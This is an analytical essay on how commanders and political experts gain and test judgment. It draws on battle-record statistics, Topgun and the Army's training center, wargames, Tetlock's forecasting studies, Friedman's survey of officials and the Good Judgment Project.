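Suppose that an average commander wins 50 percent of battles between evenly matched forces, and a skilled one wins 60 percent. We want to tell them apart by their records. A common standard allows a 5 percent risk of calling an average commander skilled and demands an 80 percent chance of recognizing a skilled one. The required number of independent battles is

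n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5 and 80 percent requirements. Over 150 battles, an average commander wins 75, with a standard deviation of about six. A commander would need about 86 wins before luck looked like a poor explanation. The skilled commander wins 90 on average and reaches 86 about four times in five.

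No general fights 150 evenly matched, independent battles. In ten battles, a commander would need nine wins to meet the same standard, and one with a 60 percent chance of winning each battle would do that about one time in 20. Among 1,000 average commanders with ten battles each, about 11 would win nine or more by luck, and an army that promotes people for their victories will promote some of them.

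Large differences show up much sooner, and about 15 battles would be enough to distinguish an average commander from one who wins 80 percent. The calculation also uses only the final result of each battle. A battle contains many smaller decisions, and a commander may see within the hour that he left a flank too weak, much as a poker player learns from single hands before the tournament ends. But a general who has won four of six battles can't tell from that record whether his whole approach to war is better than a rival's.

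Soldiers have long studied other people's battles to supplement their own experience. Reinwald (1997), in *Tactical Intuition's Role and Relevance to Combat Commanders in the Future Force*, admits that nobody can repeat war as an experiment, and turns to history as the only available substitute for a laboratory. McCown (2010), in *Developing Intuitive Decision-Making In Modern Military Leadership*, likewise advises officers to study past battles critically because they get so few chances to lead in war.

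History supplies more cases, but they are poor material for learning to recognize situations. The reader usually knows who won before he starts, and he doesn't see what the commander saw. The Prussian general Clausewitz adds in *On War* that participants often forget the doubts and arguments behind great decisions, or hide them for political reasons. Studying history can improve a commander's reasoning, but it doesn't give him the practice a poker player gets from 30,000 hands.

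### What studies of commanders have found

Clausewitz described commanders' intuition long before psychologists studied it. He used the French phrase *coup d'oeil*, a glance, for "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long reflection. Simon's account of recognition is quite similar. Modern officers like to quote the passage, but Clausewitz thought the idea applied more to tactics than to strategy, though strategists sometimes need it too.

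He gave reasons that fit the table above. A charge is over in moments, a battle takes a day and a campaign takes a year. He had seen officers who were decisive in junior posts become indecisive in senior ones, where everything around them was new. Others kept their reputation from a lower rank when they no longer deserved it at a higher one. He argued that each rank needs its own kind of genius, which is very nearly the idea of fractionated expertise. He also held that genius shows in a commander's average result, since a rash decision sometimes succeeds. As the arithmetic shows, few commanders fight often enough for anyone to measure that average.

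Klein's group observed modern officers at work. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997), a survey for the US Army, reports that experienced people in several fields, including tank platoons and brigade planning, made between 50 and 95 percent of their decisions by recognition. Another study examined real air-defense incidents aboard Aegis cruisers, the Navy's most advanced missile ships at the time, and found that officers compared options less than 5 percent of the time.

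Klein and three colleagues tested whether a first idea tends to be a good one by asking 16 skilled chess players to think aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had approved 20 of the 124 legal moves, or about one in six. Of the players' 64 first ideas, 41 were approved moves.

There is no panel of experts to judge brigade plans the way grandmasters can judge chess moves. Researchers in Klein's field instead treat the choices of experienced people as the standard, so they would miss a mistake that all of those people shared. Much of their evidence also comes from interviews, and Klein acknowledges that people may misremember or distort their own reasoning.

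The best-known failure of this kind also involved an Aegis cruiser. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahneman and Klein write that the disaster led the Navy to start a research program on decisions under stress. Crews like this one get plenty of practice with their equipment and watch aircraft on radar every day, but almost none of those aircraft attack, so the crews have little chance to learn what a real attack looks like.

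*Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command* (1990), by Brezovic, Klein and Thordsen, reports a study of student tank platoon leaders at Fort Knox, Kentucky. One researcher rode in the student leader's tank during exercises, and the team later questioned students and instructors separately about 57 decisions. The students had noticed nearly the same cues as the instructors but misjudged how much each one mattered, which lowers G in the lens model.

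The students relied on a memory of an earlier case in close to half of the decisions. The memory helped only about half of those times and occasionally did harm. They also had trouble imagining what the enemy might do next. Practice with a good instructor should be able to correct these problems.

The study also makes a good case for intuition at this level. An Army training guide told a platoon leader who met the enemy to determine its strength, composition and position, and to report them immediately. Brezovic and colleagues point out that he is then also protecting his own tank, giving orders to fire and looking for another position. If he delays for several seconds, he could lose the platoon. But recognition doesn't explain everything junior leaders do. The National Academies' *Improving the Decision Making Abilities of Small Unit Leaders* (2012) concludes that no single theory can account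 for their decisions, and one part of the committee dissented from its review of the theories.

Klein thinks recognition suits experienced people who are short of time, face changing conditions and have vague goals. He recommends comparing options when people have plenty of time, when they have to justify the choice or settle disagreements, and when they need the best option instead of one that will do. A cabinet that debates an invasion for months is mostly in the situation where he recommends comparing options. In *Professional Judgments and "Naturalistic Decision Making"*, Ross, Shafer and Klein describe their field as the study of decisions with loops of action and feedback, as opposed to one-shot decisions. Research on commanders' intuition therefore provides very little evidence about how well leaders decide to start wars.

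Military writers don't always respect this boundary. The Marine Corps Association's *Cultivating Intuitive Decisionmaking* calls for officers to decide in seconds, like Wall Street traders, although Kahneman and Klein use traders as their example of people whose intuition we shouldn't trust. Kristan Wheaton and James Kelly Morningstar are more careful. In War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, they argue that recognition works well in familiar situations but misleads people in the uncertain ones that strategic leaders regularly face.

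McCown tells a story about James Mattis, then a Marine general in Afghanistan. Three officers told him that what looked like a wedding party was really a group of terrorists, and he took 30 seconds to order an attack. According to McCown, the military had confirmed that the targets were valid by the time an investigator asked Mattis how long he had spent on the decision. Mattis answered "about 30 years". To judge his intuition, we would need to know how many similar decisions he had made and how often he had learned whether he was right, rather than how many years he had served. Most officers have made few such decisions and have rarely learned whether they were right.

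### Topgun

Armed forces can increase these numbers by staging fights. The US Navy began doing this seriously for its fighter pilots after a poor start in Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 they shot down only about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. The Navy's F-4 Phantom had no gun, because planners had expected missiles to end dogfights, and most crews had little practice in close combat. In 1968 Captain Frank Ault led a review that found faults in the missiles, their maintenance and crew training, and recommended an advanced school.

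The Navy opened that school, Topgun, in California in March 1969. Instructors flew small, agile aircraft that handled like the enemy's MiGs and used the enemy's tactics. After each mock fight, they reviewed it turn by turn with the students to find the move that had decided it. A student shot down in a mock fight in the morning could fly again in the afternoon, and graduates went back to teach their squadrons.

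When heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12.5 to one. The Air Force had not adopted similar training, and its ratio stayed at about two to one.

The Navy had also improved its missiles and its radar guidance from ships, and the two services flew different missions against different mixes of MiGs, so this was not a clean experiment. The numbers are also small. The Navy's ratios would fit counts of 29 victories to 12 losses before and 25 to 2 afterwards. If nothing had changed, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about 3 percent of the time. The Navy's pilots probably got better, but two more losses would have cut the later ratio to about six to one.

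Air Force analysts had found that pilots were in the greatest danger during their first ten combat missions, so in 1975 the Air Force began the Red Flag exercises in Nevada to let crews fly the equivalent of those missions safely.

### The National Training Center

The Army applied the same idea to ground combat at the National Training Center, which it opened in the California desert in the early 1980s. Brezovic and colleagues describe it as one of the few places where American units could train against a force that specialized in imitating the enemy. Each unit spent two weeks there in maneuvers that were as realistic as safety allowed. The weapons fired harmless laser beams, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles registered the hits. The force playing the enemy was based at the center, knew the ground, and usually won.

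The other half of the method was the after-action review, which trainers who had watched the fighting led with the unit's leaders after each battle. They discussed what the unit had meant to do, what had happened, why, and what to change next time. Junior officers could contradict their commander, and the trainers had records of positions and radio traffic to settle disputes. A commander can learn from a good review that his scouts went out too late, when all he knew from the defeat itself was that something had gone wrong. This is the kind of information about the task that helped people in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis.

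In the Gulf War of 1991, American ground forces defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours, and many officers credited the training center. But Iraq's tanks and sights were so inferior that the victory is a weak test of skill.

The center also taught some false lessons. A bush stops a laser beam but not a bullet, so soldiers could learn to trust cover that wouldn't protect them in combat. Units practised against a Soviet-style tank force in open desert, which was good preparation for the 1991 Gulf War but much less useful for fighting insurgents in Iraqi cities after 2003. The Army later built mock villages at the center and hired actors to play the inhabitants.

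### Wargames

No country can rehearse a whole war with real troops. Officers practice large operations in wargames, in which players move forces on a map or computer and rules or umpires decide the results. Prussian officers were already playing them in the 1820s.

Some wargames have taught skills that worked. In Liverpool in 1942, Captain Gilbert Roberts and a staff of mostly young women from the naval service replayed attacks on Atlantic convoys on a marked floor. They concluded that German submarines were slipping into the convoys from behind to fire at close range, and devised a search pattern to catch the submarines. By the end of the war they had trained about 5,000 officers. These officers went straight back to sea, so the staff could soon find out whether a tactic had worked.

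American officers had fought Japan in war games many times before 1941, and Admiral Chester Nimitz later wrote that nothing in the real war had surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. He was writing as a victor, and his claim seems too generous to the games. They had not prepared American captains for Japan's long-range torpedoes, which sank several of their ships in night battles off Guadalcanal in 1942.

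An umpire can also overrule a wargame result that later proves right. By Japanese accounts, officers who rehearsed the attack on Midway in May 1942 rolled dice for an American air strike and got nine hits, enough to sink two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who presided, reduced the hits to three, so only one carrier sank, and it later returned to the game. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

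Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise that cost $250 million, went wrong in a similar way. According to McCown, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. On the second day he launched a surprise barrage of cruise missiles that sank 16 American ships and killed more than 20,000 simulated personnel. McCown takes this as proof that intuition beats the analytical tools the American side was testing. But it was a single game, and McCown notes that Van Riper's staff had studied the situation methodically beforehand.

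The organizers then refloated the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do, because thousands of real troops were waiting to take part. The American side won, but anyone who judged the new tools by that result would have learned the wrong lesson.

A deeper problem with games about political decisions is that players can't tell in advance whether the results are realistic. In 1964 senior American officials and officers played the Sigma games, which explored the bombing of North Vietnam. In the games, the bombing failed to break the North's will, and the United States was drawn further into the war. The real bombing began in 1965 and went much the same way. The players could not have known beforehand that the games were right, because the assumptions about the North's will to fight came from the opinions of the people in the room. The outcome of a mock dogfight, by contrast, depends mostly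 on how real aircraft fly. Timothy B. Lee argues that an accurate simulator requires a great deal of real-world data, and this applies to human players as well.

Some human military skill does come from simulators. Modern fighter pilots and tank commanders learn much of their job in staged battles with clear scoring, repeated attempts and a strong opponent, which is closer to AlphaZero's self-play than to any training Cortés had. The tactical skill of modern armed forces is therefore a poor example for the reply from human success. It also doesn't fit the skeptics' third premise perfectly, because the Navy's mock fights were crude and few compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess, yet they probably made Navy pilots much better in real fights. Nobody has built comparable training for the decision to start a war, and most leaders face that decision without any practice.

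## How accurate are experts when they predict politics and war?

The rejoinder's seventh premise is that experts, leaders and commanders have a poor record. Few experts put numbers on their predictions, so their records are hard to check, but Philip Tetlock persuaded 284 of them to do so. During the Cold War he had watched renowned specialists on the Soviet Union contradict one another with complete confidence, and none changed their minds when they heard counterarguments. He decided to collect forecasts and wait to see whether they came true. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment*, published in 2005 and reissued with a new preface in 2017.

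### Tetlock's experts

The forecasters were professors, government officials, journalists and others who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they had worked in their specialties for more than 12 years. Between 1984 and 2003, they answered questions about many countries, some within their own field and some outside it. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a question usually offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, experts predicted whether a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or get stronger, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher.

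Accounts of the study differ on how many predictions it collected. Tetlock gives 28,000 in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, and he and three colleagues give about 29,000 in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Tschoegl and Armstrong report 82,361 forecasts in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). The larger number probably includes every probability the experts gave, while the smaller ones include each answer only once. The journalist David Epstein calls the 82,361 "probability estimates" in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). An expert who divides points among three outcomes gives three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450, which is close to the smaller numbers.

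Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Both are parts of the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions,

Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − discrimination

The term b is the share of all the forecast events that happened. The other terms are calculated by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and b.

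Suppose an expert forecasts 100 events, half of which happen. She gives 50 of them a 90 percent chance, and 35 happen. She gives the other 50 a 10 percent chance, and 15 happen. Her calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and her discrimination is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. Her overconfidence therefore cancels the benefit of her knowledge, and her Brier score is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50 percent every time.

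Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Events they called 90 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time, he said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. They also overestimated the chance of change, and specialists did so even more than people forecasting outside their field, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book. Experts who appeared often in the media tended to do worse than their obscure colleagues.

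Forecasts got worse the further ahead they looked. In a class that Edge (2015) recorded, Tetlock said that hardly anyone had done appreciably better than chance on questions about events five years ahead, and that those who did had not beaten simple extrapolation. But the people who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their specialty. The same people wouldn't keep doing well if forecasting were all luck.

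### Whom did the experts fail to beat?

Summaries of the book also disagree about this. Kahneman and Klein say that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Other accounts say that they easily beat students. Tetlock made several comparisons:

| Compared with | How the experts did |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on all three outcomes | Slightly better |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Much better |
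| Professionals forecasting outside their own specialty | About the same |
| Simple rules that predict more of the same | Usually slightly worse |
| Statistical models fitted to past data | Much worse |

The confusion comes from the third row. Tetlock called these people dilettantes, but they were experts answering questions outside their specialty, such as a Soviet specialist answering questions about Canada. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes a line from Tetlock's book saying there is no reason to think that leading scholars read new situations better than "journalists or attentive readers of the New York Times". Tetlock based this on the dilettantes, who presumably followed the news. He didn't recruit a panel of newspaper readers, and an attentive reader isn't an untrained one. The only untrained people in the study were the undergraduates, who did worse than they would have by giving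 every outcome equal odds.

Kahneman and Klein's mistake weakens their case that long-term political events are nearly unpredictable. The dilettantes' results show only that specializing adds little to a good general knowledge of world affairs. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, say that more knowledge improves forecasts little beyond about the level of someone who reads The Economist carefully.

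The statistical models are stronger evidence against complete unpredictability. They used past data to estimate how much of a trend would continue, and they did far better than the experts on the same questions. The experts must therefore have missed some regularities or given them too little weight. In lens-model terms, their low accuracy came partly from their own knowledge and consistency, not only from the environment. Gardner and Tetlock warn, however, that such methods work well until they suddenly fail. The models also need a long series of similar numbers, which exists for economic growth but hardly at all for whether a particular government will invade its neighbor.

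### Foxes and hedgehogs

Experts' accuracy depended little on their education, politics or access to secret information, but it did depend on their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two main styles hedgehog and fox, labels he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things by one big idea, such as free markets or class struggle, and are very sure of their conclusions. Foxes take ideas from many places, doubt grand theories and often say "however". Hedgehogs did clearly worse than if they had given every outcome equal odds. Foxes did better than equal odds and sometimes narrowly beat the simple extrapolation rules. Hedgehogs were especially weak on long-term forecasts in their own field, apparently because they used their knowledge to build a stronger case for what they already believed.

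Tetlock also tested how experts changed their minds. Before an event, he asked how likely they thought it was if their view of the situation was right, how likely if a rival view was right, and how much they trusted their own view. Bayes' theorem then gives the amount by which the outcome should shift that trust. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of her view, on which a coup has a 20 percent chance. On the rival view its chance is 60 percent. If the coup happens, her confidence should fall to

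(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57

Foxes and hedgehogs both adjusted their beliefs too little, and hedgehogs fell especially short when events went against them. In those cases, foxes moved 59 percent of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. In this example, a typical fox would go from 80 to about 67 percent, and a typical hedgehog only to 76. When events went their way, foxes moved 60 percent of the distance and hedgehogs 80 percent.

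Experts who had been wrong told Tetlock that their prediction had almost come true, that it would still come true later, or that it had been the right mistake to make. Few let their rivals use the same excuses. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. People who do this can learn very little from decades of practice, even when the results are definite, so experts may learn even less from political experience than its slow and unclear feedback would allow.

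Open-mindedness had a drawback too. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, Tetlock asked experts to judge many detailed scenarios in which Canada did or didn't break up. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among the foxes. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. After the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Collins sees this as a reason for caution about premortems, an exercise Kahneman and Klein both like. A team that imagines ten ways for a plan to fail may find real weaknesses but also become too pessimistic.

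### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident but thinks Tetlock made them look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Econlib, 2005), Caplan points out that Tetlock's questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts would have done very well on the dumb questions, such as whether France will invade Germany next year. An Econlib reader compared this with sports betting, where the interesting question is usually whether the champions will beat a weak team by more than the bookmakers expect, not whether they will win.

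Caplan adds, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, that the format was too easy for random guessers, whom he and Tetlock call chimps. Tetlock had sorted the possible answers into reasonable categories, so a chimp couldn't predict growth of a million percent. For economic figures, he usually set the boundaries half a standard deviation above and below the latest value. If growth was last at 2.5 percent and its standard deviation was 1.5, the middle category ran from 1.75 to 3.25 percent. On a bell curve centered on the latest value, the chances of landing below, inside and above that range would be about 31, 38 and 31 percent.

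An expert who knew those chances exactly, and nothing more, could hardly do better than a chimp that gave all three outcomes equal odds. The squared errors for the three outcomes add up to an average of 0.667 with equal odds and 0.663 with the true odds. An expert who does barely better than chance on such questions may therefore still know much more than a chimp about the economy.

Caplan's objection works against the comparison with chance but not against the comparison with simple rules, which were tested on the same questions and categories. Tetlock also adjusted the scores for difficulty. That helped foxes and hedgehogs about equally, so hard questions don't explain the hedgehogs' poor results. The experts may have given quick answers because nothing was at stake, as Collins suggests, but that wouldn't explain why they did no better in their own fields, where they should have had more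 knowledge to draw on.

Strategy depends on easy predictions as well as hard ones. A general relies every day on hundreds of easy predictions, for example that a bridge will carry his tanks or that an ally won't change sides overnight. Experts probably make these predictions well, but Tetlock left most of them out. His results cover contested questions, which are also the ones on which leaders most want advice.

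Tetlock has objected to the popular summary that experts are no better than chance. During the 2016 Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove said that people had had enough of experts, and cited Tetlock's book in support. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading". He said that ignoring experts completely is dangerous, even though many of them claim too much. He thinks political experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures, but much less good at predicting which one will happen.

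### Officers and officials

Most of Tetlock's experts studied or advised on decisions that others had to make. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested people closer to those decisions. He surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries between 2015 and 2023, collecting 63,130 judgments. They took the survey at four advanced military schools, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. About three quarters were serving in the military, and officers generally have to attend such a school when they become colonels.

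The experts were extremely overconfident. Statements they called 90 percent likely were true about 57 percent of the time, and those they called 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When they gave a probability of 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Sixteen percent of them would have scored better by answering with random numbers.

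The officials did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But if we take only their 90 and 10 percent judgments and assume there were equally many of each, the calibration error is 0.079 and the discrimination is 0.016. This means overconfidence worsened their score about five times as much as their knowledge improved it. Friedman found that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

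About 96 percent of the judgments in the survey concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The officials answered 30 to 40 such questions in one sitting, without looking anything up. Only about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident on these, but that may be because the questions were harder.

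Friedman argues that quick answers still matter to decisions because first impressions influence later analysis, and because senior officials often act on intuition even when they have time to think. His example is the Bush administration's assumption that American forces could easily stabilize Iraq once Saddam Hussein was gone.

A more serious worry is that a survey writer can make people look overconfident by picking questions with surprising answers. In 1991 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues asked Germans which of two cities was larger, drawing the cities at random from a list of large ones. People's overconfidence almost disappeared. The same people were as overconfident as usual on ordinary quiz questions that somebody had selected. Friedman chose his questions for their relevance to national security, so some of the gap between 90 and 57 percent may come from his choices.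 In Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting tournament, volunteers were right about 85 percent of the time when they said 95 percent. Friedman's officials were right 62 percent of the time, but they answered different questions.

One of Friedman's experiments largely avoids this problem. He asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, whichever group killed more and however surprising that is. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent on 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. An official who asks only whether an attack will succeed may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one who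 also asks whether it will fail.

The overconfidence was also fairly easy to reduce. Friedman showed randomly chosen participants how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes reading this and then scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, though they still did worse than a constant 50 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities, since two minutes can't have taught them anything new about world politics. Such a quick improvement suggests that these officials had rarely received this kind of feedback in careers of about 20 years. Every group told Friedman that the idea was new to them.

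### Intelligence analysts on the job

Analysts who write forecasts as part of their work have a much better record. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (David Mandel and Alan Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East. The analysts distinguished very well between events that would happen and events that wouldn't, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they predicted and events they called unlikely happened less often.

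It isn't clear how much of the difference between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials is due to skill. The analysts knew their region, had time to think, and wrote for readers who could later hold them to account. Supervisors also reviewed their drafts. But the analysts could choose what to predict, which Tetlock's experts could not, and some useful forecasts are easy, such as that a king will probably still be on the throne in six months. When Mandel and Barnes separated easier forecasts from harder ones, however, the analysts were more underconfident on the harder ones, the opposite of the usual pattern among overconfident experts.

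If this record is typical, analysis and review can correct much of what is wrong with quick intuition. The American evidence is less favorable, though based on fewer forecasts. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies. Friedman summarizes the result as strong overconfidence at first, then improvement. The agencies seem to have learned even though governments pursue nuclear weapons rarely and in secret, and the results take years to arrive. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 American forecasts on a wider range of subjects and found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall.

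### Predicting what an opponent will decide

A strategist has to predict how particular people will respond to one another, which is a narrower problem than predicting growth or elections. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this kind of prediction in *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007). They wrote short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover and a dispute between neighboring countries over river water. They then asked people which of several decisions the parties had made in the end. Experts on conflict chose correctly 32 percent of the time and students 29 percent, while guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. More experienced experts did no better than less experienced ones.

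Other students acted out the conflicts. Each received a description of one party's role, and they met and negotiated until they reached a decision, which the researchers counted as a forecast. In a later study with nine conflicts, these decisions matched the real ones 60 percent of the time. Green and Armstrong also asked people to imagine themselves in the parties' positions without acting them out. Naval postgraduate students who did this were right 31 percent of the time and younger students 33 percent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the interaction. It is hard for one person to work out how a threat will change the other side's offer, and how that offer will change the next threat, but role-players can see these responses as they happen.

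These experiments are less conclusive than their percentages make them seem. The hundreds of forecasts covered only eight or nine conflicts, and a different selection could have changed the results considerably. The experts knew about conflict in general but had only a page or two of text about the people involved, whereas a diplomat may have dealt with the same foreign minister for years. The researchers also knew the outcomes when they wrote the role descriptions and could have unintentionally given hints. Still, it is striking that acting out a conflict helped students so much when professional knowledge helped experts so little. This gives some support to the wargames that armed forces already use, at least for wars that depend on what a few people decide.

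### The fall of Kyiv that didn't happen

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Earlier that month, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, had reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Many analysts outside government also expected Russia to win the conventional war in days or weeks. Russia's army failed to take Kyiv and had left the surrounding region by early April.

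American intelligence agencies warned for months that Russia would invade Ukraine, while the French and German governments and much of the Ukrainian leadership doubted it. But the agencies underestimated Ukrainian resolve, which satellites can't show. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. Six months before the invasion, American officials had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan, where Kabul fell much sooner than they expected.

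In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien blame specialists on the Russian military for being too impressed by its new equipment and reforms. They add that few of these specialists knew much about Ukraine's army. Relying on such one-sided evidence is a failure of skill, since a better analyst could have studied Ukraine's army too.

But the forecast was plausible. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, later estimated that Russian troops north of Kyiv had outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1. Ukrainian forces also fought hard to keep the Russians from using an airfield just outside the city, and the first days might have gone differently if they had failed. Kyiv might have fallen in most replays of that month, which would make 60 percent a good forecast. Because Kyiv held, though, a 60 percent forecast would have earned a Brier score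 of 0.36, and a 90 percent forecast 0.81.

A single war can't show which of these forecasts was reasonable, however many experts made them. Those who expected a quick victory mostly relied on the same tank counts and impressions of earlier Russian operations, so a hundred of their forecasts provide little more evidence about expert skill than a few. Tetlock could average over thousands of answers about many countries, but major wars are too rare for that. People are also especially likely to remember the forecasts that failed badly.

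Scored forecasts of the wars of 2025 and 2026 would help, but few have been published. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveys hundreds of foreign policy experts every year about some 30 conflicts that might break out or get worse in the next 12 months. The experts rate the likelihood of each as high, moderate or low. These ratings allow a rough check of whether the "high" conflicts happened more often than the "low" ones, but a Brier score requires numerical probabilities, and readers can't safely translate the words into numbers. When Friedman had some of his officials answer in words, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

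## Does political forecasting improve when feedback is fast and scored?

Researchers can supply only one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, the opportunity to learn. If political experts do badly mainly because they rarely find out whether they were right, they should improve once somebody asks them precise questions and scores their answers. Scoring won't help if world politics has no patterns to learn. Forecasting tournaments can help distinguish these explanations, and the best-known one began in 2011.

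### The Good Judgment Project

American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Their research arm, IARPA, later paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events so it could learn which methods worked. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

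IARPA asked about 500 questions in four years, for example whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Most questions closed between a month and a year after they opened. The volunteers gave a probability and could change it whenever they liked. Once the outcome was known, the project calculated a Brier score for each day the question was open and averaged the scores, which rewarded people for being right early.

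This feedback was slow by a fire commander's standards, but it was definite and much better than what Tetlock's earlier experts got, because many of their questions were about events years away.

The project also ran randomized experiments. In the first year it gave some volunteers a lesson in probability, others a lesson in building scenarios, and the rest no training. It also had some people work alone and others in online teams. The probability lesson took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and adjust as news came in. Welton Chang and colleagues, in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), found that this kind of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals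 in the first year.

The project then pooled its volunteers' answers into one official forecast. A simple average tends to be too cautious, because each person knows only part of what the group knows. If ten people say 70 percent for ten different reasons, the reasons together may justify a higher number. The project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average p away from 50 percent, with a formula of this kind:

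adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, an average forecast of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent. According to *Superforecasting*, the official forecasts beat a control group's by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other four teams.

### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project picked the top 2 percent of its volunteers, about 60 people, and called them superforecasters. Few of them worked in foreign affairs. One was a retired computer programmer and another had retired from the US Department of Agriculture. The superforecasters' Brier scores averaged 0.25, against 0.37 for the other volunteers. Lower scores are better, and on Brier's original scale, which is used here, constant 50 percent forecasts score 0.5.

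That gap proves little, because any group chosen for its good scores will include some lucky people. But about 70 percent of the superforecasters stayed in the top 2 percent in the second year. If luck had been the whole explanation, only about 2 percent would have stayed there, and the group would have fallen back to the average.

Across all the volunteers, scores in one year had a correlation of about 0.65 with scores in the next, so a person two standard deviations better than average one year would be expected to be about 1.3 better the next. At that rate, the superforecasters should have lost about a third of their lead, but Mellers and colleagues found in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (2015) that they kept their high accuracy two years in a row. The likely reason is that the project had put them into elite teams, where they shared information with other good forecasters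 and worked harder. Their later record therefore reflects both individual skill and the benefits of working in those teams.

Mellers and colleagues found that the best forecasters did well on tests of reasoning, knew more about politics, and were more willing to consider that they might be wrong. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. This looks much more like analysis than like the skilled intuition of Klein's nurses.

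Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research looked into the popular claim that superforecasters were about 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. They traced it to a comparison between the project's best pooled forecasts and the prices on an internal market where analysts traded predictions. The two sides pooled their predictions differently, which may explain more of the gap than any difference in the forecasters' skill. It is still remarkable that amateurs who read the news could compete with the analysts.

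### How much did the feedback help?

Every volunteer received scores, so none of the project's experiments isolates the effect of scoring. There is some reason to doubt that volunteers learned much directly from their own results. Suppose a volunteer says 70 percent on 30 questions in a year. If she is perfectly calibrated, about 21 of the events will happen, with a standard deviation of 2.5. It would not be unusual for only 18 to happen, but 18 is also the number she would expect if the true chance were 60 percent. She would need several years of scores to notice that she was slightly overconfident.

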